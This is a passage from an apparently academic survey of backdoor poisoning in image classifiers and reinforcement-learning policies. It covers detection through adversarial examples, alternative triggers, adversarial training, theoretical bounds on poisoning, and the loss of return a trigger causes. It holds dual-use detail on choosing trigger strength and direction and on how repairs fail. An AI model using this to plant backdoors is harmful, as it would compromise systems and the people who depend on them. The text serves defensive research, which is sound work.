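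The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-10 their results were closer to those of Niu and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the image, the network assigned only 0.2% of adversarial examples to the target class. With BadNets and WaNet, the figure reached around 5% at higher poisoning rates. An even split across the 100 classes would be about 1% each, but other classes received shares similar to the target's, so a defender could not have picked out the target.

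When the attack started from triggered images, it usually had to undo the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, about 20% to 50% of these images returned to their original class, and the changes in activation pointed strongly against the backdoor direction in the later layers. The changes were much the same for images that moved to another wrong class.

None of this fully explains the disagreement on CIFAR-10, where both Mu and colleagues and Abad and colleagues used versions of ResNet-18. Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and their backdoored ResNet-18 reached 79% clean accuracy, compared with about 94% in the earlier work. Their WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of images, compared with 99.5%. But their BadNets trigger worked on 97%, and the untargeted attack showed no preference for that backdoor's target either. Mu and colleagues adjusted the attack to the backdoor, which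 may account for part of the gap, but neither paper varied these conditions one at a time.

A strong concentration of adversarial examples in one class is a reason to suspect a backdoor, but an even spread is not evidence that the model is clean. Targeting each class in turn with an attack is a better way to search for a backdoor. These attacks can also reach many classes in a clean network, so the defender has to compare how hard each class is to reach.

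Adversarial examples can concentrate strongly in the target class without imitating the trigger. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Adversarial examples moved towards the text of the target class, but their image features stayed far from those of triggered images. The researchers infer that the backdoor altered the decision boundaries and made the target class easier to reach by other routes. Their defence computes a universal perturbation and identifies the suspected target as the class whose share of predictions rises most.

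### Alternative triggers

Removing the original trigger may not make a backdoored model safe if other patterns also cause it to predict the target class. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, gave early evidence of this. They generated adversarial examples for a smoothed version of a backdoored classifier, and a person then picked out colours or cropped pieces from the resulting images. Several of these worked as triggers, although the procedure used neither the original trigger nor the training data. They concluded that anyone with access to the classifier can exploit a backdoor, not only the attacker who planted it.

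Abad and colleagues search for alternative triggers with an attack that uses the backdoor direction. They compute the direction d from the average activations of clean and triggered images, much as Karayalçin and colleagues do. Starting from a clean image, they then look for a nearby x that maximises

−ℓ(x, t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩,

where ℓ(x, t) is the loss for the target label t, φ(x) is the vector of activations and β sets how strongly the attack favors the backdoor direction. With a generous limit of 32/255 per pixel, it succeeded on 92 to 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

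To check the effect of d, they also moved the activations of clean images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% by 60% of the way to the triggered activations. According to them, alternative triggers exist because a network compresses thousands of pixel values into 512 activations, so many different changes to the pixels can produce the same shift along d. They present this as a proof that alternative triggers must exist, but it relies on assumptions about the last layer and the activations, and they support those assumptions by experiment.

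Two published repair methods suppressed the original triggers in backdoored CIFAR-10 networks but left the guided attack mostly effective. After BAN, the original triggers succeeded on 9 to 21% of images and the guided attack on 74 to 87%. After NAD, the original triggers succeeded on 8 to 10% and the guided attack on 63 to 85%. Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers themselves, with correct labels, did not help much either. For three of the four backdoors, a new search on the repaired CIFAR-10 networks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

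These figures do not establish that the backdoor survived the repair. A network without adversarial training is probably vulnerable to targeted attacks even if it never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues test the planted triggers on a clean network, where they fail as expected, but do not report a clean-network baseline for the guided attack. At one point they also define the backdoor region as all activations that the network classifies as the target, which includes those of genuine target-class images. And because the attack computes a new perturbation for each image, it finds ordinary adversarial perturbations. A single alternative trigger that worked on most images, and only in the backdoored network, would be much stronger evidence, but they leave the search for one to future work.

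### Adversarial training and backdoors

Adversarial training replaces training images with adversarial versions that carry the correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore small perturbations. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that this training makes networks more vulnerable to backdoors.

The attack put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all taken from the target class and left with their correct labels. This is a weak attack because the network can learn the class from the rest of the picture and gains little from using the sticker. Two networks were trained on the same data, one normally and one adversarially.

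| Images | Clean accuracy, normal → adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

The attack remained effective with much less poisoned data. With stickers on only 1% of CIFAR-10 training images, it succeeded 15.2% of the time after normal training and 88.9% after adversarial training. A single-pixel trigger succeeded 69.8% of the time in the adversarially trained network.

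Training for certificates also made the backdoor more successful. On MNIST, a network trained with interval bound propagation was certified correct on 84.1% of test images, but the backdoor succeeded 92.4% of the time, up from 36.3% with normal training. This is consistent with the inequality between certified accuracy and attack success, because the sticker changes a few pixels by more than the certified limit and the certificates therefore do not apply to it. If the sticker had been within the limit, the inequality would have capped attack success at about 18%.

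Weng and colleagues propose that adversarial training stops a network from using fragile features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can erase. The network then depends more on features that survive perturbation, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. As evidence, they present maps of the pixels that most affect the prediction, which follow the visible shapes in the picture more closely after adversarial training. But adversarial training also made a trigger that only removes the blue channel from a few pixels more effective on CIFAR-10, raising its success rate from 33.5% to 72.4%. They regard this trigger as a fragile feature, so their explanation is incomplete at best.

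NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, published three reviews that raise similar doubts. One reviewer found the explanation too weak because it rested on an image example. Another objected that the paper compared only the two extremes of robustness, with no networks in between, and that 5 to 10 attack steps were too few to measure robustness properly. The third said that poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, which is half of the target class, is unrealistic, though the paper also tests smaller amounts. After seeing additional experiments, this reviewer called the trade-off "real" but still wanted to know what caused it.

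In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with a range of perturbation limits. For patch triggers, attack success rose with the limit up to 12/255 per pixel, as Weng and colleagues' results suggest. At 16/255, attack success fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%.

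The type of perturbation used in training mattered more than its size. Adversarial training that moved pixels slightly, instead of changing their brightness, cut the success of a BadNets patch from 100% to 3%, with a clean accuracy of 84%. Training with random movements that left accuracy about the same cut the patch's success only to 45%. Gao, Wu and colleagues suspect that moving pixels distorts the patch, so that the network cannot learn to rely on it. Moving pixels did not work well against a trigger picture blended faintly over the whole image, but changing brightness did. When those changes were limited to 4/255, the trigger's success fell from 98.5% to 4.6%.

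The trade-off thus depends on the particular combination of trigger and training, and under the conditions of one theorem, adversarial training can even reveal poisoned data. A defender who does not know the trigger has to prepare for several kinds. Gao, Wu and colleagues combined both types of perturbation and tested the combination on seven backdoors in CIFAR-10. Average attack success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

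## What poisoned training data can plant

An attacker who can only add examples to a training set needs a model that can fit the poisoned examples while still classifying the clean ones correctly. A theory from 2021 describes when a class of classifiers can do both. Later work calculates how well the attack performs when clean data vary at least slightly in every direction, which limits a model's ability to do both.

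### Room for a backdoor

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum study classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. They assume that a true rule h* determines the label of every input, and that the learner's class of classifiers includes h*. The learner picks the classifier in this class that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

A patch function changes an input without changing its true label. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square added is still a stop sign. The attacker draws random examples whose true label is not the target label t, applies the same patch function to each, relabels them as t and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if some classifier in the hypothesis class fits the combined data without error and the learner produces a classifier that labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of new patched inputs as t.

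Whether this can work depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. It is the largest k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs that the class can label in all 2ᵏ ways, each time with a classifier that still agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1. Clean inputs almost never fall into these sets, since otherwise some of the labellings would cause errors. For a backdoor, only sets the attacker can reach count, and these consist of patched versions of inputs whose true label is not t.

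Memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because if a class can label k sets in every possible way, it can do the same with k points, one from each set. Unlike the VC dimension, which depends only on the class, memorization capacity also depends on the data and on h*, because it counts how many sets the class can label in every possible way while still labeling clean inputs correctly.

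Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor whenever the capacity is at least 1. The class then contains a classifier that is right on clean inputs and gives every patched input the label t. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so the one the learner picks makes none either. By standard learning theory, a classifier that fits m random patched examples perfectly will also give the label t to all but a fraction ε of new ones, provided that m is at least of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε, where V is the VC dimension and δ is the probability that the attack fails. The same argument, applied to the clean examples, shows that the error on clean inputs is also low.

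The number m does not depend on how much clean data the learner has. With V = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, on the order of 10,000 poisoned examples are enough, whether the learner has a hundred thousand clean examples or a billion. The poisoned share can therefore be tiny. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once and choose a label for each.

If the capacity is zero, the attack is impossible. Suppose an attack did work for every error tolerance, however small. A patch never changes the true label, so the backdoored classifier would mislabel most of the clean inputs that fell among the patched ones. If clean inputs sometimes fell there, its clean error could not be arbitrarily small, so they must almost never do so. Then h* and the backdoored classifier agree on clean data but give the patched set opposite labels, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption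 that it is zero.

This excludes only attacks that can be made almost perfect. In the version of the earlier two-weight classifier where clean data also vary slightly along the second axis, any weight on that axis causes some errors on clean data, so the capacity is zero. The planted weights (1, 3) nevertheless flipped most negative inputs and mislabelled few clean ones. A learner that minimises errors on a large training set would choose them over the backdoor-free weights (1, 0) once poisoned examples made up more than about 7% of the data.

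### Unused dimensions

The capacity is easy to work out for linear classifiers when clean data fill only s of d dimensions. Let R be the length of the longest clean input and γ the margin, the smallest distance from a clean input to the honest decision boundary. Scale the honest weights w* so that every clean score lies between 1 and R/γ in absolute value. Let v₁, v₂ and so on, up to number d − s, be perpendicular directions of length 1 in which clean data never vary. The trigger with number j adds ηⱼvⱼ to an input, and the attacker wants it to produce the label tⱼ, which is +1 or −1. The weights

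w = w* + (2R/γ) Σⱼ tⱼvⱼ/ηⱼ

achieve this for all d − s triggers. On a clean input, every added term is zero. On an input with trigger j, the added terms contribute tⱼ × 2R/γ, which is twice the largest clean score, so the label becomes tⱼ. The memorization capacity is therefore at least d − s. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 1,000 of their 3,072 dimensions, an attacker could plant at least 2,072 triggers in a linear classifier.

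In the original classifier with two weights, s = 1, d = 2 and R = γ = 1. For a trigger of size 0.4, the formula gives a second weight of 2/0.4 = 5. With that weight, the trigger raises the score of a negative input from −1 to −1 + 5 × 0.4 = 1.

The attacker does not need to know which dimensions are free. The part of a random unit vector that lies in the space the clean data fill typically has length about √(s/d), which is 0.1 if s = 100 and d = 10,000. Manoj and Blum prove that if d is at least of order s log(s/δ)/γ², this part is too short to move any clean input across the honest boundary, and a random trigger works with probability at least 1 − δ.

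Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is zero if the clean data fill a solid convex region and the decision boundary has to pass through the origin. A linear classifier that gives two points the same label also gives that label to every point between them. If it is right on clean inputs with probability 1, it must therefore be right throughout the interior of the region on both sides of the true boundary. The edges of the region add no capacity either.

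Data that fill the whole space do not always give this protection, because the class of classifiers can be more complex than the true rule requires. Consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch label up to d times, and a true rule that switches s times. Changing the label of a single point takes two extra switches, so the class can mislabel at least (d − s)/2 chosen points (rounded down). With d = 10 and s = 2, the capacity is at least 4. A uniformly random input hits those points with probability zero, so the error rate stays at zero.

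A learner can prevent a backdoor by limiting the length of its weights. Suppose the learner requires a score of at least 1 on every positive training example and at most −1 on every negative one. A trigger must then raise the score of a negative input from −1 or less to at least 1. If the trigger is no longer than the margin γ, this takes weights of length at least 2/γ, while classifying the clean data needs only 1/γ. Manoj and Blum prove that if the learner caps the length at 1/γ, no classifier fits a sufficiently poisoned training set, which reveals the attack. In the example with the trigger of size 0.4, the cap is 1 and the backdoor needs weights of length at least 5.

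### Detecting and filtering poisoned examples

Adversarial training can reveal poisoned data in a similar way for other classes of classifiers. It minimises the robust loss, which Manoj and Blum define as the share of training examples that the classifier mislabels under at least one allowed patch.

Suppose the attacker's trigger is one of the allowed patches and t is +1. To have a low robust loss on clean negative examples, a classifier must assign them −1 even when they carry the trigger. To fit the poisoned examples, it must assign +1 to negative inputs with the same trigger. No classifier can do both, so every classifier has a high robust loss on a heavily poisoned training set. A high loss therefore gives the learner good reason to reject the dataset, while a low loss means the classifier resists the trigger.

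The theorem requires the learner to know which patches leave the true labels unchanged, but the learner need not know h*. The learner must also be able to find the classifier with the lowest robust loss, which can take an impractical amount of computation. The robust losses must also form a class with a finite VC dimension, so that the loss on enough training examples predicts the loss on new inputs. Manoj and Blum point out that arguments of this kind do not explain how neural networks generalise, so the theorem does not automatically cover them. When they tried the method on neural networks that read handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and networks with a low robust training loss also had a low robust loss on test images.

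The poisoned images that Weng and colleagues used kept their correct labels, so the training data contained no contradiction to detect. The trade-off they found is therefore consistent with the theorem.

A learner who has detected poisoning may want to delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove that, under the same assumptions, this filtering problem is nearly equivalent to learning a robust classifier from the poisoned data. A learner with a good filter can get a robust classifier by running adversarial training on the examples the filter keeps. The proof that this works allows up to a third of the data to be poisoned, but it requires that the filter keep nearly all clean examples and that some classifier have a low robust loss on the examples that remain.

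Conversely, a learner with a robust training algorithm can use it to filter out poisoned examples. The learner splits the data at random into two halves, trains a robust classifier on each, and deletes every example whose label differs from the prediction of the classifier trained on the other half. A robust classifier predicts a poisoned example's true label despite the trigger, and the attacker assigned a different label, so this deletes nearly all poisoned examples and few clean ones.

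This direction allows at most a sixth of the data to be poisoned, and the training algorithm must tolerate twice the actual share, partly because when the data is split randomly in half, one half can contain more poisoned examples than the other. This factor of two makes the equivalence only "nearly" complete. The equivalence also applies only to the amount of data. For computing time, the two problems are equivalent only when the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and some sets of perturbations.

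### When clean data vary in every direction

For a linear classifier, a direction in which clean data vary very slightly offers no memorization capacity, but an attacker might lose almost nothing by using it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) covers this case with bounds that depend on how much the data vary.

In their model, each training example has a probability ρ of becoming a poisoned one, in which case the attacker adds a fixed trigger to the input and changes the label to 0. The learner estimates the probability that an input's label is 1. Let r be the average error of these estimates on data drawn from the poisoned mixture. Let h be the probability that a clean input lies further from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction, than a quarter of the trigger's length (taking the class for which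 this is larger). If the error is the absolute difference between the estimated and the correct probability, their bounds are

error on clean inputs ≤ (r + h)/(1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (r + h)/ρ.

The bounds hold if clean inputs become rarer with distance from their class average, and if the trigger is either perpendicular to the line between the two class averages or long enough relative to that line. Wang and colleagues prove them by noting that the best predictor for the poisoned mixture differs from the best clean predictor only where clean and triggered inputs overlap. This overlap is small because few clean inputs lie more than half the trigger's length from their class average in the trigger's direction, and few triggered inputs lie less far out.

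More training data reduces r but leaves h unchanged, so with enough data the overlap determines how well the attack works. When the poisoned share ρ is 5%, the sum r + h is multiplied by 20 in the bound for triggered inputs and by only 1.05 in the bound for clean ones. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds of a similar form, which show that an attack must do badly if clean data are dense where the triggered inputs lie.

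An attack counts as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast, with growing data, as a clean model's errors. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix, the best trigger of a given length points along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which clean data vary least. Along that direction, the attack succeeds if the trigger's squared length is above one multiple of ln n and fails if it is below a smaller multiple, where n is the number of training examples. The logarithm appears because the overlap between clean and triggered data falls exponentially with the squared length, while a clean model's error falls only as a power of n. The required length grows slowly, by about 22% as n rises from 10,000 to a million.

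If clean data do not vary in some direction, the overlap is zero and a trigger of any length along that direction succeeds. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's linear case, but the proof also applies to other learning methods whose error on the poisoned data shrinks at the usual rate.

The bounds imply that a larger-magnitude trigger makes a better attack. Wang and colleagues tested this by poisoning CIFAR-10 with a square patch in the corner. When they raised the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255, attack success rose from 87% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%. They also measured how far four attacks move images relative to the normal variation in each dimension. WaNet and two newer attacks, Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend, made larger relative changes than BadNets in low-variance dimensions. That fits the theory, but the support is weak because the comparison covers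 only four attacks, which differ in many other ways.

### Training with a stronger trigger

Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and afterwards. But an attacker may be able to use a stronger trigger in the training data, such as a brighter sticker, than on a real road sign. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fix the strength of the trigger used on the finished model and vary only its strength in training. In this setting, a stronger training trigger can make the attack less successful.

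The theory assumes a Gaussian mixture, in which the inputs of the positive class are normally distributed around an average μ and those of the negative class around −μ, with the same covariance matrix C. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a share φ of the training set, adds αv to each and relabels them as positive, where v is a vector of length 1 and α is the training strength. The learner fits a linear classifier with weights θ by minimising the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which discourages large weights. The theory describes the limit in which the number of dimensions p and the number of examples n grow while their ratio stays fixed.

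Two numbers largely determine the result. The benign alignment a is the average value of μ·θ, and it measures how strongly the classifier responds to the real difference between the classes. The trigger alignment b is the average value of v·θ. A negative input that carries a trigger of strength α′ has an average score of α′b − a, so

clean accuracy = Φ(a/σ) and attack success rate = Φ((α′b − a)/σ),

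where Φ is the normal distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the score within a class. Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger is almost perpendicular to μ, and remains so when C stretches it. They argue that this is realistic because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

The formulas become simple with squared loss, C equal to the identity matrix, ‖μ‖ = 1, λ = 1 and far more examples than dimensions. The weights are then θ = aμ + bv. Setting the derivatives of the expected loss to zero gives two equations:

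3a − φαb = 1 − 2φ

−φαa + (2 + φα²)b = φα

Their solution is

a = [2(1 − 2φ) + φ(1 − φ)α²] / [6 + φ(3 − φ)α²]

b = 2φ(2 − φ)α / [6 + φ(3 − φ)α²].

The trigger alignment b grows in proportion to the strength α when α is small and shrinks like 1/α when α is large. It peaks at α² = 6/(φ(3 − φ)), where the two terms of the denominator are equal. The best strength is about 6.4 at 5% poisoning and about 4.5 at 10%. Half or twice the best strength still gives 80% of the highest alignment.

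The decline occurs because squared loss penalises a score for overshooting the label (1 or −1) as well as for falling short of it. A weak trigger barely moves the scores of the poisoned examples, so the learner gains little by putting weight on it. A very strong trigger moves them so far that a small weight is enough to fit them, and that small weight has little effect when the attacker later uses a trigger of ordinary strength.

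The formulas give the following values at 5% poisoning. One column fixes the later trigger at strength 3, and the last sets it to the training strength.

| Training strength | Benign alignment | Trigger alignment | Attack success, later trigger of strength 3 | Attack success, same strength in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.032 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.080 | 42% | 42% |
| 6.4 | 0.311 | 0.104 | 50% | 86% |
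| 20 | 0.320 | 0.060 | 33% | 99.7% |

About 16% of negative inputs receive the positive label even without a trigger, because the two classes overlap. If the trigger's strength after training is fixed, attack success peaks at a training strength of about 6.2. This is slightly below the strength at which trigger alignment peaks, because benign alignment is still rising and works against the attack. If the attacker uses the same strength during and after training, success keeps growing, as the bounds of Wang and colleagues suggest, so the two theories don't conflict on this point.

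At a given strength, adding more poisoned examples always lowers the benign alignment, but it does not always help the attacker much. At strength 3, going from 5% to 10% poisoning raises the trigger alignment from 0.080 to 0.132. At strength 20, the same increase raises it only from 0.060 to 0.062, and at high enough strengths, more poisoning lowers it.

### Clean accuracy and the noise in the weights

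For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the benign alignment increases with the training strength. They also conclude that clean accuracy increases, but accuracy depends on σ too. In the worked example, clean accuracy falls from 84.1% at strength 0 to 82.9% near strength 6.2, then recovers. It falls because the weight on the trigger direction adds variation to the scores of clean inputs.

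When data are limited, accuracy can keep rising as the benign alignment increases. The trained weights then contain random noise from the particular training sample. This noise grows with p/n and makes the scores less reliable, and a larger benign alignment strengthens the real signal relative to it. For the CIFAR-10 data that Flynn and colleagues used, p/n was about 0.32. They calculate that the noise accounted for 19.7% of the variance of the scores and the trigger direction for less than 0.5%. In that setting, the gain from a larger benign alignment easily outweighs the small variation that the trigger adds.

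Flynn and colleagues prove several of their results only for squared loss: the exact formulas, the single peak at a known strength, the steady rise of the benign alignment and the choice of the worst direction. For a broader family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss, they prove that the trigger alignment is highest at some finite strength and tends to zero as the strength grows. With logistic loss, it falls at least as fast as a multiple of (log α)/α. Once the poisoned examples are very easy to classify, they hardly affect the loss and no longer influence the weights.

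The proof for the broader family does not show where the peak is or rule out several peaks. For the benign alignment, it covers only the case of unlimited data. In that case, as the training strength grows, the weights approach those the learner would get without the poisoned examples. Flynn and colleagues support the rise in between with an argument about a single step of gradient descent, which does not prove that the rise occurs in the fully trained classifier.

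Their experiments used photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, about 9,600 for training and 2,400 for testing. The trigger was a patch of 2 by 2 pixels in the top left corner, and they poisoned 5% of the data. They tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and kept the later trigger at 0.5, which changes each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 37 brightness steps out of 255. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with logistic loss, clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances gave nearly the same curves, and so did the theory. (The peaks lie at much lower strengths than in the worked example because the penalty on the weights was 10,000 times smaller and pixel values vary much less.)

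A ResNet-18 trained on the same two classes behaved the same way on average over 25 runs. The theory does not cover such a network, so this is evidence that the effect extends beyond linear classifiers, but the experiment tested only one network design and one pair of classes.

### The direction in which clean data vary least

The worked example extends to a trigger direction in which clean data have a variance s² other than 1. The trigger alignment becomes

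b = 2φ(2 − φ)α / [3(1 + s²) + φ(3 − φ)α²].

A smaller variance makes the denominator smaller and the alignment larger. At 5% poisoning and strength 3, the alignment is 0.036 if s² = 4, 0.080 if s² = 1 and 0.135 if s² = 0. More generally, Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that the alignment is highest when the trigger points along the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue. When clean data vary a lot along the trigger, a weight in that direction adds large random changes to the scores of ordinary examples, so training keeps it small. If the data hardly vary in that direction, the weight barely changes those scores, so fitting the clean examples doesn't keep it small.

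The penalty still discourages it, so the alignment stays finite at s² = 0. In Manoj and Blum's linear case, the learner can instead respond to a tiny trigger with a very large weight. Their cap on the length of the weights, like the penalty, makes very small triggers harder to plant.

Flynn and colleagues tested how the trigger's direction affects the attack on ResNet-18. They used 20 eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix as triggers, with a strength of 0.5 both during and after training. The attack was most successful along the directions of low variance. Only experiments support this result for logistic loss and deep networks.

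Low variance along the trigger helps the attacker but is not essential. In the worked example, if the attacker chooses the best training strength for each direction, raising this variance from 0 to 4 reduces the highest possible alignment from 0.147 to 0.066 and raises the best strength from about 4.5 to 10.1. An attacker could therefore accept a weaker or more conspicuous backdoor in a direction of high variance. This matters for a defence that keeps only the safe subspace, the directions along which clean states vary most.

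## How much return a small trigger can cost

A trigger that costs a classifier one wrong label can cost a policy most of the reward it would have collected afterwards.

Bharti and colleagues illustrate this with a toy environment whose states are points in a plane. The agent starts at a state called F and can move left or right. Moving left earns nothing at first but brings a later return of γ/(1−γ), the same as a reward of 1 on every following step. Moving right earns 1 immediately and nothing after that. On clean observations, the backdoored policy correctly moves left. The trigger shifts the observation upward to a point B that the agent never reaches in clean operation, and at B the policy moves right. Because the true state is still F, the agent gives up the larger return for a reward of 1. The return it gives up is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99. The attacker needs the trigger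 for only one step, and on that step the agent earns more than it would have by moving left.

### The performance difference lemma

To bound the damage in general, one has to add up the cost of every action that the trigger changes. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy on clean observations. The performance difference lemma states that

V(clean) − V(triggered) = 1/(1−γ) × average over s of [Q(s, clean action) − Q(s, triggered action)],

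where V is the expected return and s follows the occupancy distribution of the triggered policy. In words, the total loss is the discounted sum of what each triggered action would cost if the trigger disappeared straight afterwards.

The proof uses a hypothetical attacker who stops after k steps. With k = 0 the agent gets the clean return, and as k grows its return approaches the triggered one. Raising k by one changes only the action at step k (counting from 0), which lowers the return by γᵏ times the difference in Q at the state the agent has reached. Adding these losses over all k gives the lemma. Bharti and colleagues prove it for policies that depend on the whole history, so it also covers an attacker who chooses each trigger in response to earlier events.

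In the toy environment with γ = 0.9, the triggered agent is at F only on the first step, so F has weight 0.1 in its occupancy distribution. The difference in Q there is 9 − 1 = 8, and later actions don't affect the return. The lemma therefore gives a loss of 10 × 0.1 × 8 = 8, which is correct.

### A bound for Lipschitz policies

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy has Lipschitz constant L, and that no trigger moves an observation by more than r. At each step, the trigger then changes the action probabilities by at most Lr in total. Q never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so the average difference in Q at any state is at most Lr/(1−γ). The lemma multiplies this by another 1/(1−γ):

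loss of return ≤ Lr/(1−γ)².

The bound holds whether or not anybody planted a backdoor, because the proof uses only the finished policy. But no policy can lose more than the largest possible return, 1/(1−γ), so the bound is uninformative once Lr reaches 1−γ. When L = 0.5, r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.99 instead, the bound is 500 but the return can't exceed 100, and the bound is informative only for triggers smaller than 0.02.

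Part of this weakness comes from the proof, which charges the full cost of a ruined future at every step, even though an agent can ruin its future only once. A side-by-side comparison avoids the double counting. Two sets of action probabilities that differ by Lr in total disagree on a share q = Lr/2 of the probability. One can therefore run the clean and triggered policies together so that, until they first differ, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − q at each step. Up to that point they earn the same rewards. If they first differ at step t, the loss is at most γᵗ/(1−γ). Averaging over t gives

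loss of return ≤ q / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γq)].

With the same L and r, the bound is 2.0 at γ = 0.9 and 72 at γ = 0.99. No better bound is possible from L and r alone, because the loss can equal this one. This happens in an environment where a safe action earns 1 and an unsafe action ends all reward, if the clean policy never takes the unsafe action and the triggered policy takes it with probability q at each step.

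### What a small Lipschitz constant assumes

If a policy always takes one action at one observation and always takes a different action at another, its action probabilities change by a total of 2 between them, so the two observations must be at least 2/L apart. With L = 0.5, that distance is 4, so a trigger of size 0.1 cannot cause a complete switch. In the toy environment, B must likewise be at least 2/L from F, so the trigger has to be large.

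The same limit applies to adversarial perturbations. Assuming a small L therefore means assuming that no small perturbation can completely change what the policy does, which is a form of adversarial robustness that ordinary training does not provide. The perturbations that Huang and colleagues used against Atari policies moved the observation by at most 0.17. If such a perturbation switches a policy from choosing one action with certainty to choosing another with certainty, the policy's L is at least 12. For γ = 0.99, the first bound then covers only triggers smaller than about 0.0008. Many game-playing policies always take the action with the highest score, so they switch abruptly where two scores cross and have no finite L.

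### State-adversarial decision processes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid the Lipschitz constant in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their model, each state has a set of observations that the attacker may show the agent. They prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to the worst possible return. Each update sets a state's value to the lowest expected reward plus discounted future value that any allowed observation leads to, and shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ. This gives the exact answer when there are few enough states to list.

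For larger problems, they bound the lost return by 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]MD. Here M is the largest absolute reward, and D is half the total change in action probabilities under the worst allowed observation, taken at the most sensitive state. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) points out that the constant is wrong and replaces the bound with 2MD/(1−γ)².

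The environment with an unsafe action confirms the error. Suppose the safe action earns 1 and the unsafe action earns −1 at that step and every later step. With γ = 0.9 and D = 0.001, the true loss is 0.198. The original bound is 0.182, which is too low, and the corrected one is 0.200. The correction is small, but a certificate that used the original constant could be false.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 1 and D is at most Lr/2, so the corrected bound equals Lr/(1−γ)². Subtracting ½ from every reward halves this bound, because it reduces M to ½ without changing the difference between two returns.

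Andam and colleagues also replace the most sensitive state with an average over the states that the clean policy visits, which can make D much smaller. If a trigger could change the action completely in 1% of visited states and had no effect elsewhere, D would fall from 1 to 0.01. An owner can collect visited states in clean runs, but must still find the worst allowed observation at each one, or bound its effect by calculating how far the network's outputs can move.

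Researchers have mainly used these bounds to guide training. The usual method adds a penalty on D to the training loss, and Andam and colleagues adjust the weight of that penalty automatically as the policy changes. They tested simulated walking robots against 2,328 trained attackers per method and task. On the Walker2d task, a policy trained with a fixed penalty scored 6,129 without an attack and 401 under the worst kind of attack. With the adjustable weight, the scores were 5,763 and 3,866. The adjustment did not help on another task, Hopper. The scores under attack were measured only against the attackers tested, so a stronger attacker might lower them.

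An owner may prefer to fix the acceptable loss and ask how large a disturbance the policy can tolerate. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) poses this problem for policies that see only part of the state, where the disturbance is a change in the observation probabilities. The Lipschitz bound guarantees a loss of at most Δ if the trigger size r is at most Δ(1−γ)²/L, which is 0.0002 when L = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1.

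### Attackers and agents that remember

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker looks only at the current state. For a fixed policy without memory and a separate limit on each step, this assumption does not weaken the attacker. The attacker's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process in which the false observations are the actions, and such a process always has a best strategy that depends only on the current state.

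The agent's expected return can fall or rise when both it and the attacker use history. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* calculates this return when both sides play as well as they can. In a small constructed game, it is 0.25 if neither side uses history and 0 if both do. In a version of the Atari game Freeway limited to 12 decisions, it is 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, it is about 0.759 if neither side uses history and 0.817 if both do, because past observations help the agent recognise false ones.

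Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, and the later paper proves the same for policies that use history. When no such policy exists, a designer has to choose which starting states to favour.

### Noise added to observations

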